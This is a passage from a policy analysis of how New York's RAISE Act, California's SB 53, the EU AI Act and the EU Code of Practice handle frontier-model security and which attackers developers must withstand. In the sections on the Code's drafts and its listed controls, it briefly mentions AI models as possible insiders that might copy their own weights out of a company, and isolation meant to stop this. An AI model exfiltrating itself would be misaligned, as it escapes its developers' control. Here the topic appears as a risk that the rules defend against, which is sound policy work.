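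Hochul's markup was circulating while Trump was still only promising to sign the order, so the order itself cannot have prompted the rewrite, though the threat of it might have. Some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, and a state whose law matched it would have less to lose if Congress adopted such a standard. Hochul, however, presented her signature as defiance, writing, "The federal government doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI." eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) described it the same way.

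The federal campaign opposed state AI laws in general, so it gave Hochul a reason to match California but no particular reason to drop a phrase about skilled attackers. People on both sides also seemed willing to talk about foreign rivals. Leading the Future said that the RAISE Act would help China win the race for AI leadership. One of Lapowsky's sources said that the rewrite "let China off the hook", because it dropped the provision on models trained from larger ones, which was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. Both were discussing China as a competitor or as the home of AI companies, and neither raised the risk of Chinese theft.

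### How much did the legislature know about security?

The sponsors probably did not make these choices out of ignorance. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data-analysis company Palantir before entering politics. His bill mentioned sophisticated attackers from the start, and he introduced the amendment that removed the reference.

The rest of the legislature had little occasion to consider which attackers developers should have to withstand. New York's committees do not publish staff analyses like California's, so the floor debate is one of the few places where members' questions would appear. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the transcript for 12 June, records no questions about the RAISE Act. Gounardes, the only senator to speak on the bill, did so while explaining his vote. He warned about chemical and biological weapons and cited a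 recent newspaper article by the head of Anthropic, which he summarised as a plea for compulsory safety plans. He did not mention theft or security. The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1.

Later the same day, the Senate took up another of Gounardes's AI bills, on labelling AI-generated images and video. Senator Mark Walczyk pressed him on whether it would cover Snapchat filters or three-dimensional video, and how anyone could attach a label to a livestream. Senators could therefore test an AI bill's wording when they could picture what it applied to, but few of them have ever had to picture a break-in at an AI developer.

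The Senate's procedure made close scrutiny of the bill less likely. According to PolicyRisk's history, the Senate took the bill from its Internet and Technology Committee, sent it to the Rules Committee and passed it, all on 12 June. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee did consider and report its version, according to the legislative tracker Open States.

New York's legislators can take more advice than this when they have time. Senators held a six-panel hearing on a different bill, the New York AI Act, gathered suggestions for improving the text, and published them in a report (New York State Senate, 2026). New York also has one of the few full-time state legislatures. If its members have little chance to examine a security clause, legislators in states with short sessions and small staffs presumably have less.

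In January 2026 the Senate approved the amendment, which removed the reference to the attacker, by 58 to 1, the same vote as for the original text. This fits a modest version of the expertise explanation, in which lack of knowledge did not cause the deletion but meant that hardly anyone would notice the phrase's absence.

### Could the new office name an attacker?

The June text referred to sophisticated actors but gave no agency the power to define them. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, but the law no longer mentions any type of attacker for the office to define.

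The department is a reasonable choice for the job. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been "at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation" for almost a decade, and suggests that it may seek a similar role in AI. Developers will pay the office's running costs, so it won't have to compete with other agencies for money to hire security specialists.

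Section 1429 of the amended law allows the office to adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would promote safety and transparency. The examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, are providing information after a critical incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

These words would comfortably allow the office to require developers to state in their frameworks whether their security practices are meant to stop lone hackers, criminal groups, disloyal staff or state intelligence services. Developers already have to describe those practices "in detail". A framework without the statement would arguably not be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Once a developer had included the statement, the state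 could hold it to that commitment, as under SB 53.

A rule that set a minimum, by telling developers which attackers they must withstand, would be much harder to defend. The security clause requires only a description, and the law's stated intent is "to create more transparency". The office's best argument would be that the law names safety as well as transparency as a purpose of the office's powers, but the sentence that mentions safety is about reporting and publication. A court would probably conclude that the office had created a duty that is not in the law.

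If the legislature had kept the June clause and added the office, the office could have issued rules on which actors count as sophisticated and how much risk reduction is appropriate, and updated them as attackers improved. SB 1047 had a similar combination, but developers only had to consider the state's guidance.

From January 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislative leaders every year and include any changes to the law that it recommends. It could recommend that the law specify which level of attacker developers must withstand, but it will have little evidence from New York on which to base that level, because developers need not report most thefts.

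### A template in circulation

With New York's amendment, the security clause that California wrote in 2025 governs developers in the two states that matter most to the industry. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, repeats parts of California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its exception for information that is already public.

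Copying the phrase "internal or external parties" differs from borrowing "reasonable" safeguards from older data-security laws. The phrase comes from a law about frontier models, so a drafter who adopts it may well assume that somebody has already thought about the attackers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting model weights. A legislator checking a new bill against those measures would see security covered.

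A shared template also makes additions harder. If a state named an attacker that developers must withstand, companies could object that it was departing from the common text, without having to defend their security. Tech:NYC's praise for alignment between state laws shows how easily companies could make that argument.

The federal bill's definition of a critical safety incident follows California's and New York's, but it counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or any theft of them, whether or not anyone is hurt. Trahan's drafters evidently read the borrowed text closely, because they removed the injury condition that excuses developers from reporting most espionage.

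## Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the word "adequate"

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act uses this term for versatile models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, and presumes that it includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. European negotiators agreed on the clause in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they can't have copied it from that bill.

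The word "ensure" in Article 55 is demanding because it concerns the level of protection a developer achieves. SB 1047 would have let a developer defend itself by showing that its protections were reasonable. But Article 55 does not specify which attackers the protection must stop.

### Events without attackers

Recital 115 comes closest to saying which attackers developers must withstand. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* says developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and "model theft".

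These events suggest who might cause them. A careless employee could leak a model, a disgruntled one could release it, a customer could get around its safeguards, and an outsider could break in. The list distinguishes these people by their access to the model, much as SB 53 does with "internal or external parties", but not by their skill or money.

The recital is more specific about what developers should protect. It lists model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, whereas SB 53 covers only unreleased weights. The recital also suggests kinds of protection, including security policies and physical access controls, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". "Appropriate" is also open-ended, so it does little to clarify what "adequate" means.

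There is one good reason for some looseness, which is that the duty to have adequate security also covers open models with systemic risk. The negotiators decided that the Act's exemption for open models should not apply to them. But a duty to stop spies from stealing a model's weights makes no sense once anyone can download them. Lawmakers could have solved this by limiting the duty to unreleased weights, as California later did.

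### From "appropriate" to "adequate"

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning some applications and setting stricter rules for risky ones. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and so none on securing them.

In December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, adopted its own version of the AI Act. It added an article on general-purpose AI systems, which would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk uses. The Commission would adapt those requirements later.

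The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it voted 499 to 28 for a text that set duties for "foundation models", its name for broadly capable models (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Developers would have to design these models to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct a model), safety and cybersecurity (Mayer Brown, 2023). Alongside the other five qualities, "cybersecurity" reads more like a property of the model, such as resistance to tampering, than a duty to guard a data centre.

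The three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, then chairing the Council of the European Union, asked governments to agree to a compromise in a note of 28 November, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). An annex to the note contains the clause on protecting the model and its infrastructure, worded almost exactly as in the final law.

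| Text | Security wording for general-purpose AI | Computing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | – |
| Council, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt | – |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "appropriate levels" of cybersecurity and five other qualities | – |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | 10^26 |
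| Compromise text, 6 December 2023 | The same | 10^25 |
| Final Act, 2024 | The same | 10^25 |

The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that negotiators left the security clause unchanged in the eight days after the presidency's note, although they changed much else. They cut the computing threshold to a tenth of its earlier value and restricted compulsory model evaluations to the most capable models. They also added adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and reporting on energy use.

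They also discussed some dangers in detail. A draft recital in the December text mentions chemical and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. Neither this text nor the November one contains recital 115's list of leaks and thefts, so drafters probably added it after the main political bargaining. Whoever wrote the list considered how a model might leave its developer's control, but described only the events and not the attackers who might cause them.

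The negotiators reached a provisional deal on the whole Act on 9 December. In a statement that day, Hacker (2023) called the duties for the most capable models "fairly comprehensive and good" and their cybersecurity requirement "non-negotiable". Hacker complained that the computing threshold was too high and wanted the law to cover more models, but did not ask which attackers "adequate" security had to stop.

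The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, nine days before RAND announced its final report. The EU's drafters can therefore cite the lack of a scale made for AI with more justification than those in California or New York, though SB 1047's drafters specified attackers without one.

### What the negotiators left on paper

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three institutions' starting texts side by side. Some of the written comments that governments made in 2021 are also public, as are the presidency's notes from November 2023, which originally had a restricted circulation.

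These papers reveal little about the conversations in between. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (24 November 2023), a companion to the presidency's note, reports that the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, ended without agreement on foundation models. Six technical meetings and "numerous informal contacts" followed. Somebody chose the word "adequate" around this time, but the notes don't record who or why.

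The Commission is a plausible source of the clause. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Commission wrote a compromise in November, after France, Germany and Italy had rejected the presidency's plan, and that this compromise became the basis for further talks. The December text also marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2". Even if the Commission wrote the clause, it may have taken the wording from a negotiator.

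In its note of 28 November, the presidency asked ambassadors whether they could accept measurements of energy use and an exemption for open-source models. It mentioned the security clause in half a sentence and asked no separate question about it. Governments were probably not disputing the clause, since a presidency preparing for a difficult negotiation has good reason to raise disputed points.

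### Aims in the law, details elsewhere

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as a type of product safety law, which relies heavily on harmonised standards. Under this method, the legislature states what a product must achieve, and European standards bodies write the technical rules. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

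For the most capable models, Article 56 provides for a code of practice that spells out what Article 55 requires until a standard exists. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other "adequate" means. The December compromise also allowed the Commission to write rules itself if nobody finished a suitable code in time.

This method explains the security clause better than any particular worry about attackers. In its note of 28 November, the presidency described the proposal as containing "only very limited obligations", with codes of practice as the means of compliance. The neighbouring duties are also short. For example, developers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the clause does not specify by how much. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has a similarly open requirement that high-risk AI systems achieve an "appropriate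 level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

But a legislature can leave technical details to others and still specify which attackers developers must withstand. That choice is more political than technical, because it decides how much developers must spend and how much risk the public must bear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes standards for high-risk systems as providing "technical solutions", but an attacker tier is part of the problem those solutions must solve.

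It seems more likely that the negotiators left security in general to the code than that they discussed attackers and postponed the decision. If they had deliberately left the choice of attacker to the code, they would probably have told its drafters to make it. The December text lists topics that a code must include, such as identifying systemic risks and keeping technical documentation up to date. It also requires the code to cover the security duty along with the others, but it does not require the drafters to specify an attacker.

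Technology neutrality also appears in the record, but not as a reason for this clause. The presidency claimed that regulating "general-purpose AI models" kept its approach "technology-neutral". The day before, six industry associations had argued in a letter, published as DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), that rules for such models would violate the Act's technology-neutral approach because the Act was supposed to regulate uses. Both were arguing about which products the law should cover. France, Germany and Italy came closer to the usual argument about durability when they praised European standards for their "adaptive capacity", but they were talking about the whole system of rules.

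Some members of Parliament disliked handing over so much to the Commission. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, on a plan to move the rules for foundation models out of the law and into later Commission acts: "delegating is not the desired scenario".

Delegation has two practical drawbacks. Standards can be late, as those for high-risk systems were, according to the 2026 amendment. The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 now starts to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies may also dominate the bodies that write the standards. An anonymous participant told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for its 2023 lobbying report *Byte by byte*, that large technology firms multiply their influence by sending consultants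 who needn't disclose their clients. This is one person's account, published by a group hostile to the industry, but a legislature that lets experts decide which attackers developers must withstand should care who those experts work for.

### National security and the member states

The EU has a legal reason, which California lacks, to be cautious about foreign intelligence services. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Governments in the Council guard that responsibility closely and are likely to resist any EU law that seems to direct their intelligence or defence policy.

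In these negotiations, governments resisted applying the Act to their own military and security work. In its note of 24 November, the presidency listed a national security exception among the unresolved topics and called it "imperative to spell out this exception". Slovakia (2021) had raised a similar concern two years earlier, mentioning military uses of AI and private companies that supply AI to national security bodies. In these passages, the governments were concerned with their own use of AI and did not raise the question of spies stealing from a private developer.

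One edit might reflect the treaty. The definition of systemic risk included risks to "national security" on 28 November, but by 6 December this had become "public security". The later text does not explain the change, though a lawyer worried about Article 4(2) could well have asked for it. But the edit concerned the harm that a model might do, and neither version of the security clause mentioned an attacker.

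The treaty could explain why the Act does not name Russia or China. It might also explain why the Act does not use the phrase "state actors", which, read literally, would include the member states' own intelligence services. But it can't explain why recital 115 leaves out criminals, corporate spies and amateurs, since naming them would raise no diplomatic problem. The treaty also doesn't prevent a law from describing attackers by their abilities, as RAND does. The code written under Article 56 operates under the same treaty and calls for developers to state which attackers they plan for.

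The limit probably matters more for the strongest attackers. RAND thought that stopping a state's top-priority operations would require help from the national security community. In Europe, that help would have to come mostly from national agencies, which the EU can't order to protect a company. A law that demanded this level of security might therefore depend on help that no government had promised. This is a reason not to require the highest security tier in EU law, but it doesn't apply to the lower tiers.

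### Lobbying over foundation models

Companies lobbied hard while the institutions were writing these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. It also obtained several position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to governments.

Google argued that the law should focus on the most capable models only when companies used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Both companies opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material and tried to narrow the rules on transparency and environmental reporting. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

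Corporate Europe Observatory reports no request about protecting models from theft. It was looking for attempts to weaken the law, so an attempt to weaken the security duty would have supported its argument. But it cares most about fundamental rights, copyright and the environment, and could have passed over a technical security request in such a long document. The omission is modest evidence that companies were not contesting the clause.

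The letter from the six associations is better evidence, because it sets out the industry's objections in its own words. The associations complained about unclear definitions, the criteria for "high impact" models and new copyright duties, but did not mention cybersecurity. One of them, CCIA, also left the security clause out of its objections to New York's RAISE Act in 2025.

Italy, France and Germany took up the industry's broader cause. Their paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The paper mentions security only as protection of models "against abuse" and as a subject for the documents that developers would publish about each model. It doesn't discuss theft, and the three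 governments wanted no binding security duty in the law.

According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators asked at a meeting on 27 November for binding rules on cybersecurity and testing for models with systemic risk, while the presidency insisted that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The presidency's text of the next day combined the two positions by including a binding duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity and letting developers comply with it by following a code.

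Lobbying therefore probably helped to keep the duty short, since companies and their allies wanted the details in codes and standards. But the EU usually writes laws this way, and the record doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The associations had also asked for a "co-regulatory process" in which companies would help to shape the rules. The December text provided one by letting the new AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, invite developers to help draw up the code. The meaning of "adequate" would remain unclear until that code was written.

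## The EU Code of Practice, which makes developers name their attackers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, including "adequate" cybersecurity. Two public drafts, from December 2024 and March 2025, set a minimum of SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal groups and insiders. The final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has no minimum. Each developer must instead state which attackers it intends its security to stop.

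### Who wrote the Code, and what signing it does

Independent experts, not Commission officials, drafted the Code. The AI Office appointed them to lead four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Nine of the experts handled safety and security. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists their chairs as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

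The experts released three drafts before the final version and explained most of their changes. They received 354 comments on the first draft and 336 on the second. Developers also had more than ten workshops of their own, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker mentions RAND among the organisations that took part, so the drafters could consult the inventors of the five security levels.

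Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Under the Act, regulators assume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard. Signing the Code doesn't seem to earn the same "presumption of conformity", though CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that it does. The preamble to the Code's third draft warned that following the Code was not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

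Companies still have good reasons to sign. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the AI Office promised to be more lenient with signatories. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

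OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the final Code in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign. By September, most Western developers of general-purpose models had backed the Code or said they would, and Torchio and Goodger counted only one refusal among the largest companies.

### Four versions of the security commitment

The first draft, from November 2024, only required developers to describe security measures proportionate to the risk. It suggested protecting model weights in storage, in transit and in use, controlling access to them, testing defences with simulated attacks, and screening staff. The chairs asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier of severity. Elsewhere, the draft listed states, groups, individuals and autonomous AI agents as possible drivers of systemic risk, but the security clause didn't use that list.

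The chairs answered their own question a month later in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories would have to prevent theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with RAND's SL3. The draft encouraged signatories that expected state-level attackers to aim for SL4 or above.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was stricter about state attackers. It would have required security in line with at least SL4 from any signatory that could "reasonably foresee" attackers of RAND's class OC4, the standard state operations that SL4 is meant to stop. The draft also counted AI systems as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. It replaced "non-state actors" with "non-state-level adversaries", which is a better phrase because it describes an attacker's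 capability rather than its employer.

| Version | Attackers | Minimum level | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mentions only insiders | None; the chairs ask readers | Broad suggestions |
| December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged against states | A detailed list to carry out |
| March 2025 | Well-resourced adversaries below state level, and human or AI insiders | SL3 or equivalent; SL4 if the developer reasonably foresees standard state operations | Examples only |
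| July 2025, final | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | The developer decides | A list to carry out, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives |

The March draft specified which attackers developers had to withstand and mostly let them choose how. The final Code prescribes controls in some detail but leaves developers to decide how strong an attacker those controls must stop.

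### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 of the final Code, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its security is intended to protect against. These include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the signatory must consider at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

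The Code requires more than either SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act does. A signatory must describe its encryption and access controls and also say which attackers they are meant to stop.

However, the Code's categories sort attackers by whether they work for a state and whether they are inside the company. Words about strength, such as "well-resourced", do not appear after the March draft, so a teenager and a ten-person criminal syndicate are both non-state external threats. A developer that says it protects its weights against "non-state actors with limited resources" would have named an attacker in the required category.

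Other parts of the Code make such a weak goal harder to defend. Signatories commit to security that keeps the risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable", and to going ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If a model could help a trained biologist make a weapon, and its developer planned to keep out only amateur attackers, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why it is acceptable that a criminal syndicate could steal the model.

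But the company also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. CSET notes that the company must at least set them in advance, so it can't quietly relax them just before a launch. A writer in AI Frontiers who gave feedback on the Code would prefer that regulators set the thresholds, as in aviation, but thinks they are still difficult to define for every AI risk.

The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or within 15 business days in some cases. The report describes the Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. It also describes how far the measures align with international standards "or other relevant guidance". The Code suggests RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance, though four months earlier it had treated RAND's scale as a minimum.

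Outsiders will see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU therefore makes developers name their attackers mostly to a regulator, while California makes them publish an account of their security that doesn't have to name any attackers.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It also means that the commitment will cover fewer closed models as open ones improve. The Code doesn't specify whether the exemption applies to a closed model that is weaker overall but better at, say, virology.

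### Does a developer have to include states?

The Security Goal in the final Code covers insiders, non-state outsiders and "other expected threat actors". It does not mention states, but they are the most obvious attackers left for the last category.

On a strict reading, a developer that expects foreign intelligence services to try to steal its weights must include them in its security goal and implement security that meets the goal. A leading developer would struggle to say that it expects no such attempt. On a looser reading, the goal lists only the attackers that the developer intends to stop, and it can expect others without promising to stop them. The phrase "intended to protect against" supports the looser reading, while "including" supports the strict one.

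The March draft would have been harder to evade, because a regulator can argue about what a sensible company would "reasonably foresee", and the draft attached a definite level to the answer. Under the final text, even a company that accepts that it must plan for state attackers can choose which state operations to include. It might plan for broad, untargeted espionage but leave out a dedicated operation with a hundred people.

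Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes an exception for state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. This shows how a developer can mention state attackers and still exclude the ones most likely to succeed, though the report is not a Security Goal. Whether the AI Office would accept such an exclusion in a Security Goal depends on which reading it prefers.

It also depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can challenge a company's security team. If the office can't tell a demanding goal from an easy one, it will probably accept whatever goal the company writes. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, on the model of the UK's AI Security Institute.

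### What the listed controls add

Signatories must also carry out the security measures in the Code's fourth appendix, or justify using others that achieve the same objectives. According to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, developers must keep an internal register of every device that stores model parameters, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, restrict entry to data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people or equipment. They must run background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased parameters, and keep models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves out. Developers must then test these measures through outside reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws.

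The controls set a minimum level of security even when a developer's Security Goal is weak. A developer that names only amateur attackers must still vet its staff and monitor its network, so it would probably stop attackers much more capable than those it named.

Many of these controls come from the earlier drafts, some almost word for word. In the December draft they were part of a package to meet SL3, and in the March draft they were examples of how to reach it. The drafters later removed the requirement to meet SL3, which matters for controls that can be done more or less thoroughly. "Frequent" simulated attacks could mean a small consultancy trying for a week each spring, or an elite team trying for months with inside knowledge. If the developer has to stop a well-funded syndicate, hiring the consultancy isn't enough. Without a fixed attacker, how thorough the simulated attacks must be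 depends on the goal that the developer wrote for itself.

The Code also lets developers phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible for weak early versions, but it gives developers another decision they can make in their own favour.

### Why SL3 disappeared

The chairs explained the first two changes. They added SL3 in December because respondents wanted more concrete measures, and said they expected feedback on the level. In March they turned the compulsory controls into examples because respondents had found them too prescriptive, and called the result an "outcome-based approach". The final text has no explanatory notes. In their July statement the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they don't connect either to security.

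The chairs' best-documented preference, for flexibility, does not explain the final change very well. In March they used SL3 to make the rule flexible by fixing the attacker and letting developers choose their own tools. An outcome-based security rule would naturally require that a given attacker fails. By July the drafters had removed that outcome and made the controls more binding again. If they had simply wanted to avoid rules that go out of date, they would have had more reason to cut the passages on Wi-Fi networks and email filters.

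There is a better argument for flexibility about the level itself, because the same minimum doesn't suit every model. The final Code ties the goal to what a model can do. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules, but in July they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. SL3 might be excessive for the less capable of those models. But the chairs wanted the Commission to solve that problem by narrowing the rules to the most advanced models, and a minimum could have had an exception for weaker ones. The exemption for models inferior to open ones already partly does this.

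Industry complained about the December security measures. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls them "overly prescriptive" and singles out the rules on protecting stored weights. It asks for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" measures that defer to technical standards where feasible. The March draft included much of this. The paper doesn't mention SL3 or any class of attacker, and the chairs kept SL3 after hearing such complaints, so this request can't explain why they later dropped it.

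Companies were still unhappy in the spring. Another paper in the register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, complains of provisions that are "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" or that the industry is not ready to implement. Each complaint could apply to a compulsory SL3, especially the last. RAND's estimates imply that standard state operations are common, so a leading developer would have struggled to deny that it foresaw one. The March draft would then have required SL4 from companies that were reportedly still at or just below SL3 in December 2026.

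Developers also had unusual leverage, because a voluntary code has little effect if nobody signs it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft. The Commission could have imposed its own rules instead, but that would have meant admitting the process had failed.

Torchio and Goodger conclude that the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. They cite Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that companies had privileged access to the Commission through meetings and dedicated workshops. They also report that representatives of the US administration tried to influence the discussions, and that experts in the working groups saw transparency decline from around the time of the third draft. SL3 disappeared in the same period. Torchio and Goodger list whistleblower protection, the taxonomy of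 risks and adequacy assessments as the most notable changes in the final text, but they don't mention the security minimum.

Industry pressure probably contributed, given the timing and the motive. The evidence is weaker than for the cut in detail from California's SB 53, because that cut followed a documented request and there is no known request to delete SL3. The final text also restores some of the prescriptive controls that companies had criticized in writing, which would be odd if they had dictated the security rules. Perhaps they disliked the minimum more than the controls, but said so only in meetings.

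The drafters may also have doubted whether an EU instrument should depend on security levels set by a private American institute. RAND had said that its framework was not a legal standard, and it could revise the levels at any time. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must take account of international approaches. The chairs took these to include the work of standards bodies and national AI safety institutes, and RAND is neither. The final Code treats RAND as "other relevant guidance", after international standards, which fits this explanation.

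But the March draft had already loosened its tie to RAND with the words "or equivalent", and the drafters could have cut the tie completely by describing the attacker in their own words. They already had a description, "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", that makes sense to someone who has never heard of RAND. Doubts about RAND can explain why they removed the scale from the commitment, but not why they also removed that description of a strong attacker.

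The phrase "challenging legal constraints" might point to a related problem. The final commitment follows the wording of Article 55 closely, whereas the March version also covered algorithmic insights, training data and training code, which the article doesn't mention. Someone evidently brought the wording back towards the Act, as companies had asked. A lawyer could have objected to SL3 because the Act never mentions it, but the Act doesn't mention background checks either, and the Code is meant to spell out what "adequate" means.

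The drafters probably dropped the minimum because they wanted signatures and because a level that adjusts to the model was easier to defend to both lawyers and companies. Diplomacy explains less, because the drafters removed the description of strong criminals along with the references to state-level attackers, and that description would not have offended any government.

Secrecy did not prevent the chairs from publishing a security level either. They met representatives of the member states while drafting, and still put SL3, SL4 and state-level adversaries into two public documents. The final Code has separate rules for secrets. Developers send the AI Office unredacted model reports unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. The March draft similarly let companies withhold details from public versions if publishing them would undermine the companies' defences.

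### What developers had already promised

Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, already required protection against "model-weight theft by non-state adversaries", which is close to the attacker in the December draft. But Anthropic applied this standard only to models it judged to have passed certain thresholds of danger, while the draft would have applied SL3 to every model with systemic risk that had unreleased weights.

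Anthropic's policy also shows why a company's promise to itself is weaker than a minimum in a shared text. The policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. The reasoning isn't absurd, but if several companies adopted it, the least careful one could set the level for all of them. A common minimum prevents this among the companies that sign.

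Other developers had frameworks too. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and such frameworks commonly include measures to keep outsiders away from the weights. But a study cited in the same report found that, of their earlier voluntary commitments, companies had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This is a good reason to want something firmer than goals companies write for themselves.

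CSET judged that the safety and security chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices". For security, this is probably truer of the documentation the Code requires than of the level of protection. Few companies previously had to tell a regulator, for each model, which attackers they planned for and how their measures would stop them. But a company that had planned for criminals and insiders before July 2025 could name the same attackers under the Code and change its security very little.

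A company near SL3 would, if honest, list no attackers in its goal stronger than criminal groups and disloyal employees. If it also promises to stop a standard state operation, it is describing something it hopes to achieve later, and the AI Office should ask when it expects to do so.

### Can a public text specify the attacker?

The two middle drafts of the Code show that a rule can specify which attackers developers must withstand. In both, independent experts working with companies, governments and civil society named a class of attacker, described its resources and set a level of protection against it. The final Code dropped this common minimum but, despite heavy lobbying, still requires every signatory to specify the attackers it is defending against.

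The drafts are weaker evidence that such a minimum can survive. They were never binding, and SL3 was dropped before any company had to meet it. A legislature would also find it harder to set a minimum than the nine experts did. The experts could expect to revise their text within a few years, and companies could decline to sign it. A statute lasts longer and applies whether or not companies agree to it, so legislators have more to lose by choosing the wrong level.

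The Code may produce some of the evidence they would need. According to AI Frontiers, signatories must report the theft of model weights as a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, whereas California and New York require a report only if someone is hurt. By the next review of the Code, due by 2027, the AI Office will have read which attackers each signatory chose and why. It could then set the lowest security goal it finds defensible as a minimum for the other signatories.

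## Two US laws, on nuclear plants and military AI, that deal with the attacker directly

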